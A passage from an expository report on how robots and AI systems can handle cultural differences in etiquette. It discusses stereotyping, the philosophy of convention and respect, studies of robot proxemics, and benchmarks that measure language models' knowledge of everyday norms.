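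The threshold also depends on how good the best common option is. In the bowing example, the best common option is to bow to no one, which is worth 0.6, so conditioning is worthwhile once the robot identifies people's culture correctly more than 60% of the time. Assuming everyone belongs to culture A is already correct 60% of the time, so any clue that raises accuracy above that helps.

### Stereotyping

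Conditioning on culture treats people according to what is common in their group. In the country where 80% follow the usual custom, a robot that relied on nationality would give one person in five the gaze they like least, even if it identified everyone's nationality correctly. Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country, and Yuan and colleagues caution against assuming how someone will behave from their cultural identity alone.

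Being singled out can also hurt people more than bad manners do. A visitor who notices that the robot looks away from them but not from their colleague may conclude, correctly, that it judged them by their face. That makes m negative and raises the accuracy the robot needs. Even a correct guess can offend. For example, a woman born in London to Japanese parents may prefer brief eye contact but resent the robot's reason for giving it.

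The risk is lower when the system responds to what people do or ask for than when it responds to their face, name or accent. A visitor who speaks Persian to the robot has chosen to do so, and one who bows has shown how they would like to greet it. Responding to the place or occasion is safer still, because everyone there gets the same treatment. For chatbot advice, Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend presenting norms as expectations with limited scope, and letting users explain their circumstances, dispute a norm or ignore it.

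A developer can also test for stereotyping by taking a scene in which a person states a preference and changing only their name or nationality. If someone says they like direct feedback, the reward model should give a blunt reply nearly the same score whether the person is described as Dutch or Japanese.

### Small groups and people with several cultures

Each input added to the reward model divides the ratings into smaller groups. Twenty cultures, ten occasions and three levels of rank make 600 combinations, and ten ratings for each would mean 6,000 ratings of a single behaviour. Many combinations will have only a few ratings or none.

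Statisticians handle this with partial pooling, which combines a group's own average with the overall average. With n raters from the group, the weight on the group's own average is

n / (n + σ_w²/σ_b²),

where σ_w² and σ_b² are the variances within and between groups. In the invented distance example, their ratio is 1,600/289, or about 5.5. Five raters would give the group's average a weight of 0.47, 25 raters 0.82 and 100 raters 0.95. The robot's behaviour then changes gradually as evidence comes in, instead of switching once a group reaches some minimum size.

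Partial pooling suits norms measured on a scale, such as distance, but it could blend discrete customs, such as whether to bow, into a compromise between them. For discrete customs, the developer should estimate the probability that the group follows each one and then choose one. In a small community, the consensus method of Romney and colleagues can help with this.

PAL is another way to help small groups, because people from different places can share a pattern. A community with 15 raters might have much the same gaze preferences as a larger one elsewhere. PAL could then give the smaller community's members a high weight on the shared pattern without anyone deciding that the two cultures are alike.

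The same weights can describe a person with more than one culture, who might be 0.7 one pattern and 0.3 another. A mixture may be about right for the length of a gaze, but many people switch between customs instead of mixing them. Someone may bow fully to their grandparents and not at all to colleagues, and fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.5 could result in half a bow to both. In one version of PAL, each pattern's ideal point changes with the question, so it could learn "bows to elders at home, shakes hands at work" as a separate pattern if enough raters behaved that way. If too few do, the developer can let a person's weights change with the occasion, but this requires collecting more answers from each person.

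## Deciding whose etiquette applies

A conditioned reward model can predict that people from culture A would like a steady gaze and people from culture B an averted one, but it can't settle what a robot should do when someone from culture B walks into a building where nearly everyone is from culture A. More ratings won't help, because the question is whose ratings should count. One simple answer, local deference, is to follow local custom.

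### Why follow local custom?

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). He started from coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and more than one arrangement would work. For example, when a phone call gets cut off, both people find the line busy if both ring back, and nobody rings if both wait. Either person can ring back, as long as both expect the same one to do it. People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, and they would have followed a different one if others had.

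On this account, newcomers have a good reason to adopt the local rule even if the one they grew up with is just as good. But many rules of etiquette, such as how long a receptionist may look at a visitor, don't help people coordinate their actions.

Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, offers a different reason to care about those manners. She argues that treating people with respect takes more than leaving them free to pursue their goals. Someone who examines her fingernails whenever you speak to her is disrespectful even though she hasn't interfered with your plans. By being polite, we tell people directly that they matter, but this works only if they recognise the gesture. In an example Buss borrows from David Hume, a Spanish host leaves his house before his guest to show that the guest is now its master, while hosts in other countries show the same regard by leaving last. A host abroad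 who was trying to be polite could easily displease a Spanish guest. Cheshire Calhoun similarly argued in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000) that civility is a display of respect, so it depends on forms that other people share.

These two arguments can lead to different conclusions. Lewis's supports following whatever rule the people present already share, which is usually the local one. Buss's supports following whatever rule the person being addressed will understand. She says that if someone is likely to mistake a courtesy for an insult, it may be better to break one's own code to be polite to them. She also points out that people can use manners to exclude others. A group that deliberately treats a shy stranger with its own formality may be rude while following all of its rules.

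A developer should ask whether a norm mainly coordinates a group, as queueing does, or mainly expresses respect to one person, as eye contact does.

### What authority does local etiquette have?

Philippa Foot argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that a rule of etiquette can apply to people without giving them a reason to obey it. Her example is the rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, which applies even to people who think it is silly. Similarly, a survey can establish that a custom exists in a city without showing that a robot there ought to follow it.

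Buss replies that once we know an action would be rude in its context, our obligation to avoid it is as real as our obligation to keep a promise, although stronger reasons outweigh it more often. She thinks the obligation comes from the respect we owe people, and the local code only determines how we express that respect. For a developer, this means the reason to follow a custom is what it does for the people the robot meets. The robot has little reason to follow a custom that neither helps those people coordinate nor makes them feel respected.

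Local deference is also difficult because a place rarely has just one etiquette. Suppose 55% of a city's residents come from culture A and 45% from culture B, but 70% of people in the district around its hospital come from culture B. The hospital's robot will use a steady gaze if it defers to the city but avert its gaze if it defers to the district, and the developer can't determine from the principle of local deference which boundary to use. A lifelong resident of the city who comes from culture B is also as local as anyone else. In practice, following "the local norm" often means pooling the raters inside some boundary and adopting the largest group's norm, which has the same faults as pooling the whole world's raters. Brief glances may again be the better choice.

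Locals can also be wrong about their own customs, as the landlords were when they underestimated how many others would rent to an unmarried couple. A letting agency's chatbot that followed the supposed custom might discourage couples whom every landlord would accept. Asking raters both what they approve of and what they think others approve of would reveal such mistakes.

The most serious objection concerns customs that demean someone. Buss describes a caste code in India that required Brahmins to humiliate people they regarded as untouchable. When speaking to a Brahmin, those people had to call themselves something like "your humble dog" instead of "I". Buss considers this bad manners as well as injustice, because the code denies some people the respect that manners exist to express. She doesn't object to hierarchy as such. Students can defer to teachers, for example, without anyone implying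 that students are worthless.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about other cases. Critics of the rule that men should hold doors for women think it implies that women are inferior. Its defenders think it expresses respect, even if it reflects false beliefs about how women differ from men. Buss doesn't settle the dispute, and a robot's developer may not have to, because the robot can hold the door for everyone. Likewise, if local custom is to speak formally to some visitors and curtly to others, the robot can speak formally to them all. Treating everyone the same way doesn't always work, since a robot can't greet everyone first.

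### Convention and morality

One way to limit deference would be to follow local custom on convention but not on morality. The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a test for telling them apart, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. Researchers tell a child about an act, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school, and ask whether it is wrong. They ask whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or in another place where there was no rule against it. They also ask for the child's reasons.

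Most children can distinguish moral rules from conventions by their fourth birthday. They usually say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher or the rules allow it, because it hurts someone. They say that wearing pyjamas is wrong only where a rule forbids it, and they cite the rule, other people's expectations or the risk of punishment. Turiel concluded that moral judgements concern harm, justice and rights, while conventions help people coordinate and can change by agreement.

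A developer could ask local raters similar questions. If they say that a long gaze is rude in their country but would be fine in another, they are treating the rule as a convention, and the robot can follow it there. If a custom requires the robot to serve every man before any woman, raters may say that this would be unfair even if the building's manager ordered it. That judgment would be a reason for the robot not to follow the custom.

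#### Does the distinction hold everywhere?

The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues doubted that people in all cultures distinguish moral rules from conventions in the same way. In a 1987 study, they compared orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Christians and Jews in Chicago. In one scenario, an eldest son got a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death. In another, a widow ate fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either, while the Indian participants judged both to be serious moral offences.

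Turiel's group replied that the Indian participants believed these acts were harmful. Those participants thought eating the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation, and that eating fish could arouse the widow and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. If so, the two groups of participants disagreed about the facts, not about whether morality concerns harm.

Jonathan Haidt tried to rule out that explanation by asking people whether anyone was hurt. In one of his scenarios, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. People in Recife, a poorer city in Brazil, were more likely to treat such acts as moral offences than people in Philadelphia, but social class made a much larger difference than location. Haidt's test also counted a wish to punish the act as a sign of moral disapproval, which is a weakness because people punish breaches of convention too. Two later studies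 by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's and still found acts that people called harmless but wrong regardless of local rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether Turiel's account applies across cultures.

Manners can be hard to classify with the test. Shaun Nichols asked Americans about a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts had allowed it, as they did about hitting. Nichols attributed this to disgust. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the act had affected anyone badly, 71% of participants said it had affected the other guests. Kelly and Stich (2007) are among the critics who argue that the features Turiel used to identify moral judgements don't reliably occur together.

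A custom that looks like mere convention to a developer may therefore be a moral matter to the people who follow it. That is usually a reason to take more care over it, since breaking it will upset them more, but it isn't a reason to follow every custom that locals consider moral. Turiel's test shows only whether a person is making a moral judgement, not whether the judgement is correct. People who support a caste code, for example, may sincerely believe it is right everywhere.

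Royzman's group suggests that it is more useful to ask whether an act would still harm someone if everybody in the community accepted it. Torturing a puppy would still cause harm, but wearing pyjamas to school would not. By this standard, a robot can avert its gaze wherever people consider that respectful, but it shouldn't refuse to help someone because of their caste, however widely people accept the practice. The question is harder than it looks, since in one of the group's experiments, people who tended to give quick, intuitive answers were more likely to say that harmless acts would remain wrong even if a whole culture had agreed to allow them. The developer should also report the answers of people whom a custom disadvantages separately, because averaging them with the majority's could hide them.

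### How people respond to bad manners

A system that follows the wrong custom will offend people, and cultures differ on what the offended person should do about it. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) surveyed 22,863 people about ten scenarios, including singing in a library, listening to music on headphones at a funeral and taking too much from a shared resource. For each, participants rated how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, avoid the person in future, talk about them to someone else, or do nothing. The figures for physical confrontation come from two other scenarios in which somebody had already responded that way, so those figures are not fully comparable with the rest.

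| Response | Average rating (0 to 5) | Countries where it was rated highest | Correlation with median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | 31 | 0.45 |
| Angry remark | 2.61 | 26 | −0.36 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Avoiding the person | 2.02 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | – | −0.67 |

Nearly everywhere, people thought worse behaviour justified a stronger response. They disagreed about which response was best, and the worldwide averages for doing nothing and making an angry remark were almost equal. People in richer countries were more accepting of gossip and less accepting of confrontation. The researchers suggest that gossip may partly replace punishment as countries become richer, but they surveyed each country only once, so they couldn't observe a change.

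Given these results, complaints are a poor measure of whether a robot is polite. In a country where the proper response to bad manners is to do nothing, visitors may dislike a robot without telling it so. Where people prefer to punish bad manners with gossip, they may complain to each other or in online reviews. A developer who compared front-desk complaints in two countries could wrongly conclude that the robot was ruder in the country where people were more willing to object.

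The robot may also see people being rude to each other. For minor offences, doing nothing seems the safest default, especially because visitors might resent a scolding from a machine even more than the angry remarks from people that the study asked about. Reporting someone to the staff is a kind of talking behind their back, which people in some countries would accept more readily than people in others.

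About four fifths of the participants were students, most of them in large cities. Differences between countries were much larger than differences between cities in the same country or between students and other people. But the samples could not show whether villagers or poorer people would answer differently. The researchers adjusted everyone's ratings to have the same average, so the results show which responses people prefer but not how strict they are overall.

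### Do people hold machines to human etiquette?

Everything so far assumes that people expect a robot to behave like a polite person. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021), in *Making Appearances*, tested this by having either a robot or a person come too close to someone. Their 85 participants, most of them Dutch, stood searching a *Where's Waldo?* poster for characters. After a minute, a stranger or a wheeled robot 140 cm tall approached from the right and tried to get within 45 cm. Observers then rated the participants' reactions from video.

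Participants reacted less to the robot than to the person, averaging 9.71 and 11.26 respectively on a combined scale from 3 to 15. Approach speed, either 0.4 or 1 metre per second, made no significant difference. Joosse and colleagues suggest that people may be more lenient towards a robot because they assume it doesn't know any better, much as they forgive a small child.

That is only one interpretation. The robot's motors were noisy and the person wore trainers, so participants may have heard the robot coming and been less startled by it. The robot was also shorter than the person. Participants showed fewer pleasant reactions to it as well as fewer unpleasant ones, which looks more like indifference than forgiveness. They stepped away from the robot about as much as from the person, so they may have wanted just as much space from it. By the researchers' own calculation, the study needed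 136 participants.

Even if people are lenient with robots now, developers shouldn't rely on it. If people are lenient because they believe robots don't know the rules, that leniency may disappear as robots become more capable. For instance, people may expect a robot that speaks fluent Persian to understand *taarof*.

Rules for robots may also vary between cultures differently from rules for people. In an earlier survey, *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014), Joosse's team showed 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina videos of a virtual robot approaching a group. Participants preferred the robot to stay out of people's intimate space, as they would expect of a person. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did, and the Argentinians' answers were more like the Americans'. This is surprising, because Argentinians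 wanted some of the smallest distances from human strangers in the 42-country study. A developer who used data on distances between people to set the robot's distance could get the order of these countries wrong.

But the survey is weak evidence about the countries themselves. Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, list its sample as 86 Americans, 66 Argentinians and only 29 Chinese people. The Americans were 43 years old on average and the Chinese participants 30, so age could explain some of the difference. Lim and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots, and concluded that inconsistent methods and small samples make the findings hard to generalise. One pair of studies comparing Germans and Arabic speakers had 24 participants each.

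Human etiquette is therefore a reasonable starting point for a robot, but its developer has to ask people about the robot itself, because some good robot manners have no human equivalent. In a second experiment, Joosse and colleagues found that a robot could make a better impression by using motor noise to signal its intentions.

### Four encounters

Developers' published rules partly settle whose etiquette applies. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Under both, a business can adjust the default manner of a model it uses, within limits, and users can adjust it further. A hotel could tell its chatbot to be formal, and a guest could ask it to relax. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This is a reason to respect local customs, but it is too general to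 decide between two that conflict. Most people never give a model instructions about manners, so developers still need sensible defaults for different kinds of encounter.

#### A robot in a station queue

A robot that joins a station queue to collect a ticket for a passenger should follow the local queueing custom, because the order of service works only if everyone uses the same rule. The expectations that count are those of the people waiting. A tourist may come from a country where people let the elderly go first, but if the robot lets an elderly person in front of it for that reason, everyone behind it loses a place under a rule they never accepted. The robot should make exceptions for urgent needs, such as those of a passenger who can't stand for long, whatever the custom.

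People waiting at an international station may not share a custom for queuing. The station can then create one by painting a line on the floor or handing out numbered tickets. By Lewis's argument, almost any clear rule is better than letting each passenger follow their own custom.

The robot also has to recognise a queue, which can be difficult for current robots. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots in a large European airport. In one scene, three people are waiting at a café when a robot heads for the gap between the first and second. Those two move apart to let it through, but it stops and wiggles from side to side while they stare at it. The second person makes even more room, but the robot turns and goes around the queue, forcing the third person to step aside. The robot avoids hitting anyone, but it treats the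 people as obstacles in an open space rather than as a queue.

In another scene, a robot stops in front of two groups of passengers, who can't tell whether it is giving way or stuck. When they start to walk around it, it moves off again, and a mother has to pull her child along to get past. Giving way is courteous only if people can tell that the robot is doing it. Brown and colleagues selected clips that illustrate problems, so the study can't show how common they are.

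#### A visitor served by a host-country system

When the reception robot greets a foreign visitor, how long it looks at them hardly affects anyone else. Buss's argument therefore applies more strongly than Lewis's, and the visitor's understanding matters most. That understanding can differ from the visitor's custom at home, because many travellers expect local manners abroad and may even enjoy them. A developer should therefore ask raters what they would consider polite from a receptionist in a country they are visiting, as well as from one at home.

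The gaze example can show when the local custom is a good default. Suppose the building is in a country where culture A prevails, and some of its visitors come from culture B. Half of these visitors know that a steady gaze is polite there and value it at 0.8, while the other half value it at 0, as before. If v is the share of people in the building who come from culture B, the average value of a steady gaze is

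(1 − v) × 1 + v × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0) = 1 − 0.6v,

and the average value of brief glances is 0.8(1 − v) + 0.7v, or 0.8 − 0.1v. The local custom is better as long as v is below 40%. If none of the visitors know the custom, it is better only below about 22%. A town hall with few foreign visitors could reasonably use the steady gaze for everyone, while an airport hotel should probably use brief glances.

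The robot can depart from this default when the visitor gives it a reason to, for example by bowing or asking for something. It shouldn't guess from their appearance, because such guesses are often wrong and can be very offensive.

#### A video call between two cultures

A video call has no local custom to defer to unless one side is clearly the host. Leaving both sides to be considerate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two people each have their own form of greeting, and each switches to the other's form with probability a. They will use the same greeting only if exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of

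2a(1 − a).

If two people with different customs each decide independently, and with the same probability, whether to adopt the other's custom, the chance that they match is never more than one half. If both always adapt, they never match. They need a rule for who adapts, such as having the seller follow the client's custom. A meeting assistant could suggest one beforehand. It should also propose a single rule for matters that affect the whole call, such as whether people may interrupt, and let the participants change it.

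The assistant can treat expressions of respect differently, because software can adapt how a person comes across to each listener. A live translator could choose forms of address that the listener will recognise as polite. The listener's expectations should guide the form, but the speaker has to keep control of the message. If the translator turns a firm refusal into a hint, a listener used to bluntness may think the deal is still possible. Gaze-correction software, which alters a person's eyes so they appear to look into the camera, can also change the message. If a participant looks down out of respect, the software would erase the gesture without notifying anyone. Such tools should therefore let speakers see and refuse changes to what they are expressing.

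#### An email to a foreign recipient

When someone asks an AI system to draft an email to a company in another country, the recipient's expectations should shape the greeting, the formality and the directness of the request, because the recipient will read it without a smile or tone of voice to help. In terms of Brown and Levinson's politeness formula, the system should estimate social distance, power and the size of the imposition as the recipient would see them. The country where the system runs is irrelevant, and the sender's own customs matter less than they would in person.

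The recipient's previous emails are better evidence of the etiquette they expect than their nationality is. If a manager in Tokyo signs off with her first name and writes two-line messages in English, an elaborate apology for disturbing her could seem strange. She also knows the sender is foreign, so she probably doesn't expect a perfect imitation of Japanese business correspondence.

The system can use the recipient's norms to judge how a phrase will sound, but the sender still decides what to say and how far to adapt, because the email goes out in their name. The sender may want to sound friendly even if the recipient's colleagues would be more formal, or may find the expected degree of humility degrading. The system should point out the changes it has made for the recipient and offer a plainer version.

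## Testing the model against local raters

Once a developer has decided whose etiquette applies, they still have to test whether the finished system follows it. The best judges are local people who supplied none of the training data. A good overall score isn't enough, because a model can be accurate about manners in general and still miss most of the differences between places.

### Four language models and 90 societies

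In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested four language models against the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They asked each model to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give each of the survey's 150 scenarios. They asked each question five times, averaged the answers and compared the averages with the survey's results for 90 societies.

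| Model | Size of differences between societies (survey = 100%) | Correlation with the survey across societies | Correlation with the survey across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column shows that, within a given society, the models ranked the scenarios much as its people did. A model can do this without knowing anything about that particular society, because some judgments are shared nearly everywhere, such as that kissing is out of place in a job interview. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to the local average than 82% of respondents' own ratings were, although in the society where it did worst the figure was only 17%.

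The other two columns measure knowledge of cultural differences. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did, and they correlated only weakly with how strict each society was about a given scenario. Correcting for sampling error in the survey and inconsistency in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40, so sampling error doesn't explain why they were weak.

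Most of the survey's participants were students, so the models' estimates might have been accurate for the general population. To check, the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings and compared its answers with those of the students alone. The correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The developers of all four models have since released newer ones, which may do better.

### Compressed differences and a wrong pattern

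Underestimating how much societies differ is a separate error from assigning the differences to the wrong societies. Suppose people in four countries rate a robot's steady gaze from 1 to 6, and three models estimate each country's average rating.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Size of differences | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local raters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 100% | – | – |
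| Model P | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 40% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Model Q | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Model R | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0% | – | 1.0 |

Model P ranks the countries correctly but understates the differences between them. Model Q predicts differences of the right size, but between the wrong countries. A developer who measured only the size of the differences would choose Q, while correlation alone would make P look perfect. Average error isn't enough on its own either, because Model R, which makes the same predictions for every country, has a lower average error than Q.

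Model P is easy to repair. Multiplying each estimate's distance from the overall average by 2.5 gives exactly the right answers. The four real models have both faults, so the same repair would make them worse. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 1, the model's have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them is r, then the average squared error is

1 + s² − 2rs,

assuming that the model gets the overall average right. Ignoring the country gives an error of 1. With GPT-5's average figures (s = 0.49 and r = 0.27), the error is 0.98, so its knowledge of societies hardly helps. Stretching its differences to full size (s = 1) raises the error to 1.46. The error is lowest when s equals r, which would mean shrinking GPT-5's differences even further. A developer therefore has to improve the pattern before correcting the size.

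### Which differences the models knew

The models predicted some cultural differences much better than others. GPT-5's correlation with the survey across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models generally did better on behaviour that survey participants considered vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about these differences, which would give the models more to learn from. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviours. If it is right, models are probably unreliable on how long a receptionist should look at a visitor, because people seldom write about it.

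Estimates were also more accurate for more developed countries, but most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how unusual a society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios.

Asking in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in the size of the differences. But the bigger differences weren't always more accurate. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own language, the added differences matched the survey better than the English ones in only two of the four models.

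Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a good test case because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Translation can't explain the differences between their answers, and the language of the question doesn't indicate the country. None of the four models recovered the differences, in English or in Arabic. They scored between −0.19 and 0.10 on a measure where 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. A chatbot that adapted its etiquette to language alone would treat Algerians and Saudis alike, and naming the country might not help.

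The researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But the models' answers weren't especially close to what Americans said in the survey. When the 90 societies were ranked by how well their surveyed norms matched these answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The models therefore seem to default to their own estimates of American norms, which may differ from the norms Americans actually hold.

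### NormAd and EtiCor

Most etiquette benchmarks give each case one correct answer instead of an average rating. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can judge behaviour in short stories set in 75 countries. *EtiCor* (Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi, 2023) collects statements about etiquette in five world regions, and *EtiCor++* (Dwivedi, Singh and Modi, 2025) enlarges the collection.

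| | NormAd | EtiCor | EtiCor++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 2,633 stories | 36,347 statements | 47,720 statements |
| Places | 75 countries | 5 regions | 5 regions |
| Main sources | Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website | Official websites, tour guides, magazines, tweets | EtiCor, official websites, travel sites |
| Possible answers | Acceptable, unacceptable, neutral | Acceptable, unacceptable | Acceptable, unacceptable |

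For NormAd, GPT-4 turned the Cultural Atlas's descriptions of etiquette into stories that followed a norm, broke it or had nothing to do with it. The team then paid people in the United States, Mexico and India to check a sample of 300 stories. They confirmed that the stories matched the Cultural Atlas, but this doesn't show that people in all 75 countries agree with it. To write a "neutral" story, the team borrowed a norm from a different part of the world and checked that it was irrelevant to the norms the Cultural Atlas listed for the country, though people there might still have an opinion about the borrowed norm.

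NormAd's most useful feature is its three levels of help. A model gets either the country's name, the country's name and a general value such as hygiene at meals, or the specific rule. GPT-4 judged 88% of the stories correctly when it had the rule, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories. With only the country's name, the best models scored 51 to 56%. A developer can diagnose a mistake the same way, by giving the system the local rule and running the case again. If the system now gets the case right, it lacked the knowledge, but if it still gets it wrong, more facts about the culture won't be enough.

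#### What one correct answer hides

One correct answer per country leaves out disagreement within the country, as CRISP's single reference norms do. If a country is split 60/40 on a custom, a model that predicts everyone will agree with the majority gets full marks, while a local person chosen at random has a 40% chance of being marked wrong.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant view in each country. Scroope writes in *Indian Culture*, on the Atlas website, that each community in India has its own idea of respectful behaviour, depending on region, language and religion. NormAd has a single set of answers for the whole country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) instead collects everyday practices from people in five regions of India, but warns that even these regions are a simplification.

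EtiCor's labels cover much larger areas. EtiCor++ marks "Women and men generally eat together" as unacceptable for the Middle East and Africa, a region that stretches from Morocco to Mozambique. The way material was selected also makes each region look more uniform than it is. EtiCor left out Israel, Congo and South Africa because their cultures differed too much from the rest of the region. EtiCor++ added some southern African countries but removed practices specific to certain religions and tribes. A system could therefore do well on EtiCor++ and still offend the people whose customs were removed.

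#### Scores so far

Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, ran the same four models on NormAd and EtiCor. The best, GPT-4o-mini, scored 58% on NormAd and 74% on EtiCor. Random guessing would score about 33% and 50%, so the gap doesn't mean that the model knew EtiCor's norms much better. The models are old, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

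The region a model scores best on also depends on the benchmark. Dwivedi's team found in 2023 that early models did best on North America and Europe, and Rao's team found a similar advantage for English-speaking countries. GPT-4o-mini, however, did best on East Asia in NormAd and on India in EtiCor, so a developer shouldn't conclude from one benchmark that a model serves a region well.

A more recent paper, *Robustness of Cultural Norm Reasoning Under Language and Context Perturbations*, uses NormAd to test consistency. In its experiment, 12 models judged the same scenes while the researchers varied the language, the amount of context and whether the context was consistent. A developer can run this kind of check without knowing the correct answer, because rewording a question shouldn't change whether the behaviour is polite.

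### Testing with new local raters

Benchmarks can reveal large gaps in a model's knowledge of etiquette, but the developer of a reception robot also needs people to judge the robot itself. In each place where it will work, local raters should watch it greet visitors and say whether people there would consider its behaviour polite. They should judge the robot as well as the reward model's predictions, because a reward model that correctly predicts a 60/40 split among raters can still produce a robot that always does what the 60% prefer.

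These raters must be people whose answers were not used in training. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish between testing on new questions, on new groups and on answers from a later period. A robot may do well with new visitors in a country covered by its training data but badly in one that isn't. If the developer plans to use the robot in new countries, they should leave some countries out of training completely and test the model on those.

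Reward models need a slightly different version of the 90-society test because their scores have no fixed zero. For each culture, the developer can use the model to predict the share of people who prefer brief glances to a steady gaze, then compare that with the actual share among new raters. The developer can apply both the size and correlation measures to these shares.

Even a perfect model won't match a limited sample of raters exactly. To find out how well it could do, the developer can split each country's raters at random into two halves and correlate the halves' averages across countries. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full sample is

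2h / (1 + h),

and the highest correlation a perfect model could expect is the square root of that. If h is 0.68, the reliability is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. Eriksson and colleagues found an average ceiling of 0.90 in their data, far above any of the models' scores.

### Results for each group

The developer then has to decide how to combine the results. Wu and Bodhwani describe three options: averaging over all raters, averaging over groups so that each counts equally, and reporting the result for the worst-served group. Suppose 90% of the test raters in the gaze example come from culture A.

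| Behaviour | Average over raters | Average over groups | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gaze for everyone | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Brief glances for everyone | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The average over raters favours the steady gaze only because culture B has so few raters. It is still the right figure for predicting overall visitor satisfaction if visitors have the same mix of cultures as the raters. To judge whether the robot serves each group, the developer needs the other two columns and preferably each group's separate result.

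The worst-served group's score is easy to misread when there are many groups. If there are 20 groups with 25 raters each, and the robot's manners satisfy exactly 80% of people in every group, the lowest score will typically be around 65% by chance alone. With 100 raters per group, it will be around 73%. Before changing the robot, the developer should recruit new raters from the group that seems worst off and check whether their score is also low.

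### Disagreement within each country

A model can match a country's average or most common answer and still miss how much people there disagree. Suppose 70% of a country's raters want a robot to hold a steady gaze, 20% prefer brief glances and 10% want it to look away, but the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The error looks small because only a tenth of the answers are misplaced, but the prediction leaves out everyone who wants the robot to look away. Wu and Bodhwani use the same figures to argue that developers should check separately for views a model has left out.

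Training on cultural data can make a model's answers less varied. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small language models on answers to the World Values Survey from 14 countries, then asked them to answer as particular people from those countries. Training made the models' answers more similar to those of the people they were imitating, but it also made the models give the most common human answer more often. People chose that answer about 50% of the time, and the trained models chose it more often. On average, people used 3.6 different answers to a question, while the trained models used little more than one.

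The researchers also measured how much answers differed between people from different countries, on a scale from 0 to 100. People scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. The researchers call this cultural flattening, but their measure also picks up disagreement within countries. If two countries had identical cultures and everyone in both was evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the score would be 50. The trained models therefore lost a lot of human variety, but the scores don't show how much of it was cultural.

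### Flattening and caricature

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure that covers only differences between countries. For each question, they compare each country's distribution of answers with the average distribution across all countries. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. They average these divergences separately for the model and for humans, then divide the model's average by the human one. A ratio below 100% means the model makes countries too similar (flattening), and a ratio above 100% means it exaggerates their differences (caricature).

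For example, suppose 80% of people approve of a steady gaze in one country and 20% in another. If a model predicts 60% and 40%, the measure gives 10%, although the predicted gap is a third of the real one. For small and moderate gaps, the measure falls roughly with the square of the gap, so a result of 50% means the predicted gaps are about 70% of their real size. If the model swaps the two countries, predicting 20% and 80%, the measure gives 100%. Chae's team acknowledges this weakness and suggests also checking the order of the countries, which the correlation in the 90-society test does.

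The team applied the measure to four language models that simulated people's answers to surveys about values and personality. When the prompt described a person only by country, the models exaggerated national differences, with results from 184% to 501%. When it gave a detailed invented biography, the models understated those differences, with results from 14% to 59%, yet the biographies usually produced the closest match to each country's real answers. The team drew biographical traits such as beliefs and lifestyle from the same list for every country, which may explain part of the understatement.

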